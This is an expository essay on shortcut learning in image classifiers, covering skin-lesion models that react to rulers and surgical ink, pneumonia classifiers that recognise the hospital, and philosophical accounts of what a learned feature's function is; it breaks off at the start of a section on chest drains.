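# Rulers, hospital markers and snow: the intended and acquired functions of image classifiers that learned shortcuts

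## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean to say that a learned feature has a function?

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to a category, such as malignant or benign. Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable weights. Training finds weights that work on examples, so developers do not write the rules for telling categories apart. Some classifiers that scored well in testing turned out to respond to something that merely accompanied what their designers wanted them to detect. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, reports that skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the pictures. Rulers were among the things left in the frame that could explain this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*,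 trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and found that it did worse at a third. They also found that a network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from using the image alone. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a wolf detector that responded to snow, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

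It is natural to say that each classifier should have detected one thing but detected another. The word "should" implies that the classifier, or some part of it, is for something, roughly as a heart is for pumping blood. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes such claims true, and their theories disagree about cases like the ruler.

### Training and testing

Training starts with labelled images, such as photographs of moles tagged malignant or benign. The network takes in the pixels and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which serves as its estimate of the probability that the mole is malignant. A formula called the loss turns the gap between that number and the label into a penalty. For a mole labelled malignant, an output of 0.9 gives a small penalty and an output of 0.2 a large one. An algorithm then works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss on the images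 just processed, and moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this across the whole collection, usually many times. The procedure uses only pixels and labels, and no step in it refers to cancer.

During training, the network acquires learned features, which are internal states or directions in its activity that respond to some property of the image and affect the output. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe early layers that work as edge detectors and later ones that are sensitive to parts of objects. Nobody assigns these roles to the layers. A feature might respond to a mole's ragged border or to the evenly spaced ticks along a ruler.

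A network with enough weights could memorise its training images, so developers hold some images back for a test. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from their two main hospital systems in a training group, 10% in a group for adjusting settings and 20% in a test group. They split by patient so that no one's chest X-rays appeared in more than one group. A good score on held-out images is decent evidence against memorisation, but much weaker evidence about what the network responds to, because a random split gives both groups images collected in the same way. If doctors laid rulers beside the moles that worried them, rulers will appear in both the training and test images, and a network that labels a mole malignant because of the ruler will pass the test.

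Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had been using location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three would also fit any further pictures from the same source, so collecting more of them could not distinguish the rules.

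The worse classifier can even score higher on a same-source test. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two programs that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The first learned from the raw posts, where the word "Posting", a leftover of the message format, appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group. The researchers removed many such clues from the posts before training the second. The first program was more accurate than the second on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages that the researchers collected separately (57.3% against 69.0%).

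Medical researchers therefore distinguish internal tests, which use new images from the same source as the training data, from external tests, which use images from a different source. External tests are better at exposing reliance on features peculiar to one source, but they can miss shortcuts that work across sources. If doctors everywhere place rulers beside the moles that worry them, a classifier that depends on rulers could pass an external test.

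Prevalence, AUC and specificity come up constantly in these tests. Suppose a classifier scores ten moles, two of which are cancers. The prevalence of cancer, the share of cases in the group that have the disease, is 20%. The classifier gives the cancers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives the eight harmless moles 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The cancer scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a cancer and a harmless mole, so the AUC is 0.875. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but to act on them, somebody has to choose a cut-off above which a mole is flagged. A cut-off of 0.35 flags both cancers and two harmless moles. The specificity, the share of healthy or benign cases correctly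 called negative, is then six out of eight, or 75%. A cut-off of 0.7 would raise the specificity to 100% but miss one of the cancers.

Suppose that both cancers and two of the harmless moles came from a specialist clinic, and the other six moles from a general practice. Take a rule that gives every image from the clinic a 1 and every image from the practice a 0, whatever the mole looks like. It scores the cancer higher than the harmless mole in 12 of the 16 pairs and ties them in the other four. Ties count as half, so its AUC is also 0.875. The rule needs only a difference in prevalence between the two sources (50% and zero here) and some mark in the image that identifies the source. Public data sets still make such rules possible. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pooled collection of brain scans in which almost all the images without a tumour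 come from one source.

### Shortcuts and targets

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. They distinguish shortcuts from the other rules a network could implement by where each rule fails. Most rules do not even fit the training images. Some fit those but fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on both sets of images but fail on images that differ in a systematic way. The intended solution works on all three.

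Geirhos and colleagues did not present the phenomenon as new. They list older names for it, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to understand questions and was reading the questioner's face. They also tell of laboratory rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was surprising given how poor a rat's colour vision is. The rats were smelling the paint. (The story rests on a colleague's recollection, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

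They concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise includes intention in its formal definition, saying that a correlation is spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended. Its example is a classifier that sorts waterbirds from landbirds by relying on the background. The background is a shortcut if the designers want to sort by the bird, but if they want to sort by habitat, it is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction. The network and its weights could be the same in both cases.

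Some researchers define shortcuts by causation instead. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes them as correlations that predict well in the training data but have no causal relation to the target task. That definition fits a scanner's quirks better than a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let air out from around a collapsed lung. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The drain is there because of the collapsed lung, so the two are causally related. The drain is still a shortcut, because patients who have one have usually been diagnosed already, and the classifier does worse on the patients who still need a diagnosis. Rulers seem to be a similar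 case, if doctors use them because they suspect cancer. It is therefore hard to define shortcuts without referring to what the designers wanted.

The intended target of a classifier is what its designers wanted it to detect, such as cancer, pneumonia or wolves. The rewarded target is what the training score measures, which is agreement with the labels in the training data. The two can differ even when the images contain no shortcut such as a ruler. Zech and colleagues, for example, used labels that came from radiologists' written reports rather than from fresh examinations of the patients. Human curators read the reports for one hospital system, and language software processed them for the other two. A network trained on the software's labels lowers its loss by matching what the software extracted from the radiologist's report.

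A correlate is a property that accompanies the intended target in the training data but is distinct from it, such as a ruler, a hospital or snow. Some of these correlations hold in the world at large, like the one between cows and grass, while others exist only because of how someone collected the data. Training doesn't reward detecting either kind of correlate for its own sake. A feature that responds to rulers lowers the loss only to the extent that images with rulers are labeled "malignant".

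### Two senses of "function"

When Geirhos and colleagues write of a network learning a function, they use the word in its mathematical sense, meaning a mapping that pairs each input with one output. Every classifier computes a function in this sense, including the one that depends on rulers. A network cannot fail to compute the function that it computes, so the mathematical sense gives no basis for saying that it should have done something else.

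Hearts have functions in another sense. A heart pumps blood, and it also thumps. Both effects are regular, and a doctor with a stethoscope can put the thumping to good use, yet pumping is what hearts are for and thumping is a side effect. On the account that dominates the philosophy of biology, the difference lies in history. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring, and that is why there are hearts today; the noise came along with the pumping and explains nothing about why hearts are here. An effect that explains why a thing was kept or reproduced is its selected-effect function. (Philosophers also call this the etiological account, from the Greek for "cause".)

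An account of this kind explains how something can malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because the function depends on what such glands did in the past rather than what this one can do now. Saying that the gland malfunctions is not a moral judgement and does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. Functions can also be lost. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function.

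Most versions of the account do not require evolution, so they could apply to learned features even though these features do not have offspring. Several philosophers accept learning in place of natural selection, and one proposal is that it is enough for a process to keep some things and discard others, without copying any of them.

Unlike a heart, a learned feature seems to be about something. An engineer who says that a feature represents rulers may mean only that it responds to them, and Landau and Keren grant that this is fine for most engineering purposes. Philosophers require more of a representation, because a representation can be wrong. It misrepresents when it represents something as being so that is not. A simple causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it, cannot account for such errors. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in poor light and takes it for a cat.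 Since a fox caused her state, the theory implies that states of this type represent "a cat or a small fox", and so Joan has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, a feature that responds to both cancers and rulers would represent "cancer or ruler" and could never be wrong about either.

Teleosemantics is the proposal that what a state represents depends on its function. If Joan's state has the function of registering cats, then it misrepresents when a fox triggers it, just as a heart malfunctions when it fails to pump. Landau and Keren apply the point to machine learning, where an internal state may correlate with many things at once, so something besides correlation must determine which of them it represents.

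Suppose a feature inside a skin-cancer classifier responds to rulers and pushes the output towards "malignant". Whether its function is to detect the target (malignancy) or the correlate (rulers) might depend on its training history, and in particular on which of its effects explains why training kept it. It could also depend on how the feature is used within the system. Philosophers call the part of a system, or the user, that acts on an internal signal the signal's consumer. In a frog, the eye sends a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue. The feature's function might also depend on the designers' intentions, as a trackpad is for moving the cursor because its makers designed it to do that.

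## Did skin-cancer classifiers learn to detect rulers?

The ruler story usually starts with a classifier built at Stanford University. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (*Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, 2017) took a network that could already sort photographs into 1,000 object categories and retrained it on 129,450 clinical images of skin, covering 2,032 diseases. The images came from 18 online repositories and Stanford's medical centre. Dermatologists had labelled them, not always with a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. The team compared the classifier with doctors only on lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

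At least 21 board-certified dermatologists took the same test, saying for each picture whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The first task was to tell the most common skin cancers from harmless growths called seborrheic keratoses. The second was to tell melanomas, the deadliest skin cancers, from ordinary moles. The third repeated the melanoma task with dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin. The network had an AUC above 0.91 on every task and did better than most of the dermatologists.

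The paper does not mention rulers. The team made saliency maps, which shade each pixel of an image by how much a small change in it would affect the loss. From nine example images, they concluded that the network responded mostly to the lesions and ignored the background and healthy skin. This is the paper's only finding about backgrounds, and it is evidence against ruler detection, but nine images are too few to exclude a response that occurs only when a ruler is in the frame.

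### The 2018 letter

*Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) reported that the algorithm more often classified a lesion as malignant when the image had a ruler in it. The three-page paper was a reply to two letters about the promise and pitfalls of automated diagnosis, one of them titled "Automated Dermatological Diagnosis: Hype or Reality?". Three of its five authors had worked on the 2017 classifier, which is probably why people tend to treat the remark as a finding about the 2017 paper.

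Retellings have made the claim stronger. Altmetric, a service that collects online mentions of research papers, lists a post about "a famous dermatology paper" whose model turned out to be "using rulers to make predictions". That describes a tendency as if it were the basis of the predictions. In the strongest version, the network detected rulers instead of cancer.

In the strongest version, the classifier detects only rulers, outputting 1 if there is a ruler in the image and 0 if there isn't. Its AUC would then be 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of cancers that have a ruler and the share of harmless lesions that have one. To reach 0.91, the two shares would have to differ by 82 percentage points, with rulers beside, for example, 90% of the cancers and 8% of the harmless lesions. Esteva and colleagues did not count rulers, so this is not strictly impossible. But the difference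 would have to be about that large in all three tasks, and it is hard to believe that nobody on the team would have noticed.

The weaker claim, that the algorithm classified images with rulers as malignant more often, is much easier to believe. But it is far less informative than it sounds, because of how rulers get into photographs.

### Why rulers and ink accompany suspicious lesions

Dermatologists use a checklist called the ABCDE rule to spot melanomas by eye, and the D stands for diameter. Treatment recommendations also depend on the size of the lesion, according to Plastic Surgery Practice. In a survey described by Dermatology Times, 92% of dermatologists carried rulers, compared with 44% of medical students and 22% of the internal medicine group. All the groups judged diameters most accurately from photographs that included a ruler. So a dermatologist recording a worrying lesion has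 a good reason to put a ruler beside it, and less reason to do so for a mole that looks harmless.

Ink has a similar explanation. Surgeons draw on the skin with a violet marker to show where they will cut, so ink in a photograph suggests that someone had already decided to remove the lesion. Ink may be informative even among cancers. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separated melanomas that had spread deeper into the skin from those that had not. The study kept images with surgical markings in its data, and it acknowledges a theoretical risk that the lesions doctors outlined were the more suspicious-looking ones, such as thick melanomas.

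Lesions with a ruler or ink beside them will therefore tend to be worse than lesions without. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 lesions with a ruler and 100 without, and that 40 of the lesions with a ruler and 10 of the others are cancers. A flawless classifier that ignored rulers would still label 40 of the ruler images malignant and only 10 of the others. The pattern that Narla and colleagues reported would appear if the algorithm relied on rulers, but also if it ignored them and classified lesions accurately.

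Correlations in the audit images can mislead an auditor about what a network has learned. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-lesion network on images that contained no artificial microscope lens. They then audited it on images in which they had pasted the lens onto many of the melanomas. A standard auditing method, which tests whether a property can be read off the network's internal activity, assigned the lens more importance as its correlation with melanoma in the audit images rose. The lens's share of the total importance reached 12%, although the network could not have learned to rely on a lens that was absent from its training images.

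*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with simple coloured shapes. The researchers trained models on images in which one property made a label less likely, then reversed that correlation in the audit images. An audit based on correlations between the images and the outputs got the direction of the property's effect right only 18% of the time, while a method that measured the effect inside the model was right 92% of the time.

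Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the mark in an image. The lesion is then the same in both versions, so it cannot explain a difference in the classifier's output.

### Adding the mark to the same lesion

Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University ran such a test on a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. The classifier mistook 17 of the 107 moles for melanomas without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

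Sensitivity, the share of cancers that a classifier correctly flags, rose from 95.7% to 100%, a difference of one melanoma. Ink raised the scores of both cancers and moles, but the classifier was already flagging nearly all the cancers, so almost all the additional flags were false alarms.

The researchers also cropped the marked photographs to exclude the ink. Specificity rose to 97.2%, with three false alarms. This was higher than on the unmarked photographs, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture, either of which could have helped. Comparing the marked and unmarked photographs therefore gives better evidence of the ink's effect.

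Two years later, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested rulers. They again used images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, but this time they added the marks digitally. A scale bar is a ruler-like marking that shows the size of things in the image, and its design varies by manufacturer. The team superimposed six designs on each of the 130 images and kept a set without scale bars for comparison, for 910 images in all. They gave these to Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images.

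On the plain images, the specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 43.9% and zero, and at zero the classifier called all 107 moles melanomas. The sensitivity was 87.0% on the plain images and between 87% and 95.7% with the bars, which was not a significant change. The classifier never flagged more than 22 of the 23 melanomas with any bar, so it missed at least one even when it flagged every mole.

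Because the bars were added digitally, the lesion image was the same each time, with no change of angle or lighting. This makes the experiment better controlled than the one with ink. According to *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which reused the group's plain images, the group found no statistically significant difference between superimposed rulers and real ones. This counts against the objection that a pasted-on bar might disturb a network in ways that a real ruler would not. So does the fact that two of the six bars did not significantly reduce the specificity. If the classifier reacted to anything foreign in the picture, all six should have reduced it.

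The finding of "no significant change" in sensitivity is weak evidence because there were only 23 melanomas. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on plain images ran from 67.9% to 95.5%, and the classifier had already flagged 20 of the melanomas, so it could flag at most three more. The fall in specificity is stronger evidence because it was measured on 107 moles and is far too large to put down to chance.

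These tests don't show how the classifiers came to respond to the marks. The ink study suggests that markings may have been more common beside the melanomas in the training images. Rane and colleagues tested whether such a correlation could produce this reliance, though with a different artefact and a research network. They trained ten versions of the network, after pasting their microscope lens into a chosen percentage of the melanoma images, from zero to 90%. The more melanomas had the lens, the more of the network's accuracy came from relying on it. The lens's share of the importance at the output, measured against the other artefacts and the disease categories, rose from about zero to 43%. A correlation in the training images is therefore enough to produce this kind of reliance, and it is the most likely explanation for the commercial classifiers too.

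### Rulers, frames and plasters in the public images

Many research classifiers learn from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection whose images often contain marks. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reports that its annotators and software found 3,445 images with ruler marks in the 2019 ISIC training set, 621 with ink, and 9,187 with vignetting, the dark shading around the edge of a picture.

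Rulers are only weakly associated with malignancy in ISIC images. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) counted artefacts in these images by hand and found that rulers were about 1.39 times as common in malignant cases as in benign ones. It also cites earlier research in which rulers were associated with benign lesions. With a ratio of 1.39, a rule based only on the presence of a ruler could not get an AUC above about 0.64, even if every malignant image had a ruler in it. So no classifier trained on these images could have become good by detecting rulers alone.

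The link may be weak partly because many benign lesions in the archive had also raised suspicion. Doctors had biopsied every lesion in the ISIC images that Esteva and colleagues used, for example, including the benign ones. If doctors measure whatever they are about to biopsy, rulers will distinguish suspicious lesions from unsuspicious ones, but not cancerous lesions from benign ones that also looked suspicious. Rulers can therefore be associated with cancer, with benign lesions or with neither, depending on who took the photographs and which of them went into the collection.

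A weak link in the data can still have a drastic effect on single images, however. *Targeted Data Augmentation* found black frames around about 26% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones. A rule that looked only for frames would have an AUC of about 0.6, which is poor. Yet when the researchers inserted a frame into images that their networks had called benign, almost all of the predictions switched to malignant. Frames are rare in benign images, so a network loses little in training by treating a frame as strong evidence. The cost appears when somebody puts frames around moles. (Training on images with artificially added frames and rulers made the switches less frequent.)

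Marks can also push the output towards "benign". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examines the individual units of a network trained to tell melanoma from other skin conditions. One unit responded to measurement scale bars, and the network used it slightly more for "melanoma". Another responded to blue sticking plasters and a third to reddened skin, and the network used both strongly for "other". Errors towards "benign" are more dangerous for patients, because a plaster that counts against melanoma could help a cancer go unnoticed, whereas a false alarm over a ruler leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

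Bissoto and colleagues studied classifiers that stayed accurate without the lesion. These had been trained on ISIC images and a second collection, the Atlas of Dermoscopy. According to *CAMEO*, the clues left in the pictures included rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame. The result shows that the images contain information about the diagnosis outside the lesion, but not which mark carried it or how much a classifier relies on it when the lesion is visible.

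Researchers often use heat maps to check whether a classifier relies on rulers, but these maps can mislead. *CAMEO* describes a ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images from HAM10000, another public collection. The mapping method consistently highlighted the ruler, which the paper attributes to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges, and a ruler consists mostly of such edges. A bright patch over the ruler may therefore reflect the mapping method more than the classifier. The scale-bar experiment doesn't have this problem, since it compares the classifier's answers directly.

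### Do recent classifiers still do it?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find classifiers relying on features other than the lesion, though mostly not on rulers. *From What to How* (2025) examined a melanoma classifier built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Two of its most influential internal components responded to red or pink colouring in the background. When the researchers altered the red colouring in the test images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. As with the plasters, redness made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma.

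This case is less clear-cut than a scale bar along the edge of the image, which doesn't change the medical evidence. Redness in the lesion itself can be a legitimate sign of melanoma, as the paper notes, and changing the image's colour can change the lesion as well as the surrounding skin.

General-purpose models that take in both images and text are now an alternative to purpose-built classifiers. Janizek and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models by asking them whether skin lesions were malignant and using their own method to list the visual properties that seemed to affect the answer. They then edited images by hand, which confirmed dependencies that the method had suggested. Because the method needs access to a model's internal workings, the team used OpenFlamingo, a small open model, and could not apply the method directly to commercial systems.

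These studies show that newer designs are still vulnerable, as one would expect if the cause lies in the photographs. None of them repeats the scale-bar test on a skin classifier now on sale, so it remains unknown whether the current version of Moleanalyzer-pro, or any of its competitors, would still classify a mole as a melanoma because of a scale bar.

### Alongside the lesion, or in place of it?

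A classifier that "detected rulers" could have responded to the ruler as well as the lesion, or to the ruler instead of the lesion. The AUC figures from Heidelberg help distinguish these two cases. Every image in each marked set had the mark, so the mark's presence could not help the classifier rank melanomas above moles. To rank them better than chance, the classifier had to use the rest of the image.

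The AUC was 0.922 with ink on every lesion and 0.969 without it, so the classifier still ranked melanomas above moles nearly as well. The ink mainly raised the scores while the cut-off stayed the same, and a higher cut-off for inked images would have prevented much of the resulting error. At least two of the scale bars seem to have had the same effect, because four of them reduced the specificity but only two significantly lowered the AUC.

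Those two bars brought the AUC down to 0.848 and 0.520. Adding the same amount to every score cannot change their order, so the bars must have done more than shift all the scores equally. At 0.520 the order was close to random, and the scores contained almost no information about which lesions were cancers. It is fair to say that with that bar in the picture, the classifier was responding to the bar instead of the lesion. Yet the same classifier had an AUC of 0.953 on plain images, so it had certainly learned to tell melanomas from moles and could do so without a ruler.

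"Ruler" may also be too broad a word for what the classifier had learned to detect. Six bars that a person would call rulers had very different effects, and two of them did not significantly reduce specificity. The classifier might respond to a certain spacing of ticks, a thick white line, or the design of one manufacturer whose equipment was used where the melanomas were photographed. The experiment did not identify which property of the bars changed the output.

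Moleanalyzer-pro was probably not using the bars to measure the lesions, as a dermatologist would. If it had been, it would presumably have classified some of the moles as benign because they were small, but with the worst of the six bars it classified none of them as benign. Some other systems do use rulers for measurement by design. *GraphDerm* (2025) describes a skin-lesion classifier with one component that finds rulers in the image and another that estimates the physical scale of the pixels, so detecting rulers is part of its intended function.

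## Did chest X-ray classifiers detect the hospital instead of pneumonia?

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a ruler by adding one to the picture or cropping it out and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. They can't simply crop out a hospital's effect on an X-ray, because the scanner, the way technicians position patients and the software that stores the file can affect the whole image. Zech and colleagues instead compared how pneumonia classifiers performed at different hospitals, and then changed how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data.

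The study used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

The researchers give two reasons why Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was so high. First, most of its images were portable X-rays, taken at the bedside of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas every Indiana image came from an outpatient. Second, the software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports marked an image as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal standard than the other two systems used. Some of the difference in prevalence may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients.

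### How far the hospital alone can go

A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score would detect pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.86 on the two systems' combined images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the 15,868 images with pneumonia but only 20% of the images without it. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same system, and the tie counts as half a correct ranking.

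Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked their pooled test images only by hospital system, and it reached an AUC of 0.861. The rule uses no information about the patient's lungs, yet it scored higher than any of their trained networks did on images from a single hospital system. A network trained on images from both systems could therefore score well largely by recognising the hospital.

They trained three networks, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. These are the AUCs for pneumonia on held-out images:

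| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 when it was tested on images from Indiana, which had supplied none of its training data. This drop is the study's best-known result, but we can't tell from it alone whether the network had learned to detect pneumonia, the hospital or both.

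### Evidence that the pooled network also detected pneumonia

The scores within each hospital system are more helpful, because recognising the system cannot help a network rank images that all come from it. On Mount Sinai images, the pooled network had an AUC of 0.805, almost the same as the 0.802 of the network trained on Mount Sinai alone. On NIH images, it had 0.733, against 0.750 for the network trained on NIH alone. So within each system, the pooled network detected pneumonia about as well as the network trained only on that system.

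The pooled AUC of 0.931 is what one would expect from a network that separated the two hospitals almost perfectly and was moderately good at detecting pneumonia. If the network ranked every Mount Sinai image with pneumonia above every NIH image without it, which covers 73% of the pairs, and did no better within each system than the table shows, its pooled AUC would be about 0.93.

The pooled network's score fell to 0.815 at Indiana because all the images there came from one system, so it lost the advantage of sorting images from two hospitals with very different prevalences of pneumonia. Its ability to detect pneumonia doesn't seem to have collapsed at the new hospital. It did slightly better there than within either of the systems it trained on, and better than both of the other networks did at Indiana.

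However, Indiana supplied only 39 positive cases. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled network's 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, so that network may not have been the best of the three there. The small sample also weakens the finding that the two single-hospital networks did not get significantly worse at Indiana. They did get significantly worse on each other's images, which included many more positive cases.

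A good score within one hospital system doesn't prove that a network relied on the lungs, because other features of the images can correlate with pneumonia there too. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department using portable X-rays, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so identifying the department would help a network predict pneumonia.

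The department was not very informative, though, because nearly all of those portable X-rays came from the wards. A rule based only on the department would have an AUC of about 0.51. Portability itself is a better clue. The published counts imply that about 40% of these portable images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 17% of Mount Sinai's other images. A rule based on that difference would have an AUC of about 0.60, still far below 0.805. Indiana's images all came from outpatients, so a network could not have ranked them by separating bedside X-rays of inpatients from the rest. Other correlates, such as the patient's age, could have contributed, but the network is unlikely to have reached these scores without responding to signs of pneumonia at all.

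### Changing only the prevalence

The comparison between hospitals doesn't establish whether the difference in pneumonia prevalence led the pooled network to rely on which hospital an image came from, since Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in many other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each system. Overall prevalence was 5% in every group, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two systems varied. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out images from both systems and on the images from Indiana.

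The third column of this table gives the AUC, calculated from the prevalences, of a rule that uses only the hospital. The last two columns give the researchers' results.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
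| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two source hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as it did internally. As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal score rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is the best evidence in the study that a pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions, because the networks had the same design and image sources, and the researchers changed only how well the source predicted the label.

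It is less certain that skewed prevalence made the networks worse at Indiana. All four skewed groups performed worse there than the balanced group, as expected if the networks gave higher pneumonia scores to Indiana patients whose X-rays resembled one hospital's images. But the external test again depended on 39 positive cases, and the intervals for the most skewed Mount Sinai group (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The researchers tested whether each network did worse at Indiana than internally, not whether it did worse at Indiana than the balanced network.

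In the original pooled data, pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, yet the network trained on those data scored 0.815 at Indiana, well above any network in this experiment. This may be because it had far more examples of pneumonia to learn from. The original data contained nearly 16,000 pneumonia images from the two systems, whereas each artificial group contained about 1,000 patients with pneumonia. With enough examples, a network may learn to recognize both the hospital and the disease, even when the hospital strongly predicts the disease.

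### The metal marker

People often retell the study as showing that the classifier diagnosed pneumonia from a small metal token. Technicians place this token on the patient to distinguish left from right, and its style varies between hospitals. The study includes a heat map that highlights the token. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) come close to this version in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, where they cite Zech and colleagues as finding that networks can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays.

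The heat map came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital system. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The token was a legitimate clue for that network, because its designers wanted it to detect the hospital. The map is evidence that the token helps to identify a hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

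The network trained to identify the hospital could also do so without the token. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region alone indicated the NIH. On average, about 36 of the 49 did so with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. The token can be in only a few of them, so painting over it would not have hidden the hospital. Differences in how a hospital takes, processes or compresses its X-rays could leave traces throughout the image.

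Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* provides some direct evidence about markers in disease classifiers, using heat maps for a network trained to find diseases in NIH images. For one patient, the network's estimate of pneumonia was higher than for 97.5% of the images, but the map gave negative weight to two of the most suspicious-looking areas of the lung and the most positive weight to the lower edges of the frame. Other maps gave weight to side markers and to the word "PORTABLE" printed on the image. A handful of maps can't show how often this happened, and heat maps have the weaknesses discussed in the ruler example. Since all these images were from the NIH, the maps suggest that the network was responding to the type of scanner rather than to differences between hospital systems.

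### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Testing a classifier on X-rays from another hospital may show that it depends on the first hospital's tokens. The test may not show that a classifier depends on chest drains, because doctors in many hospitals use drains to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax).

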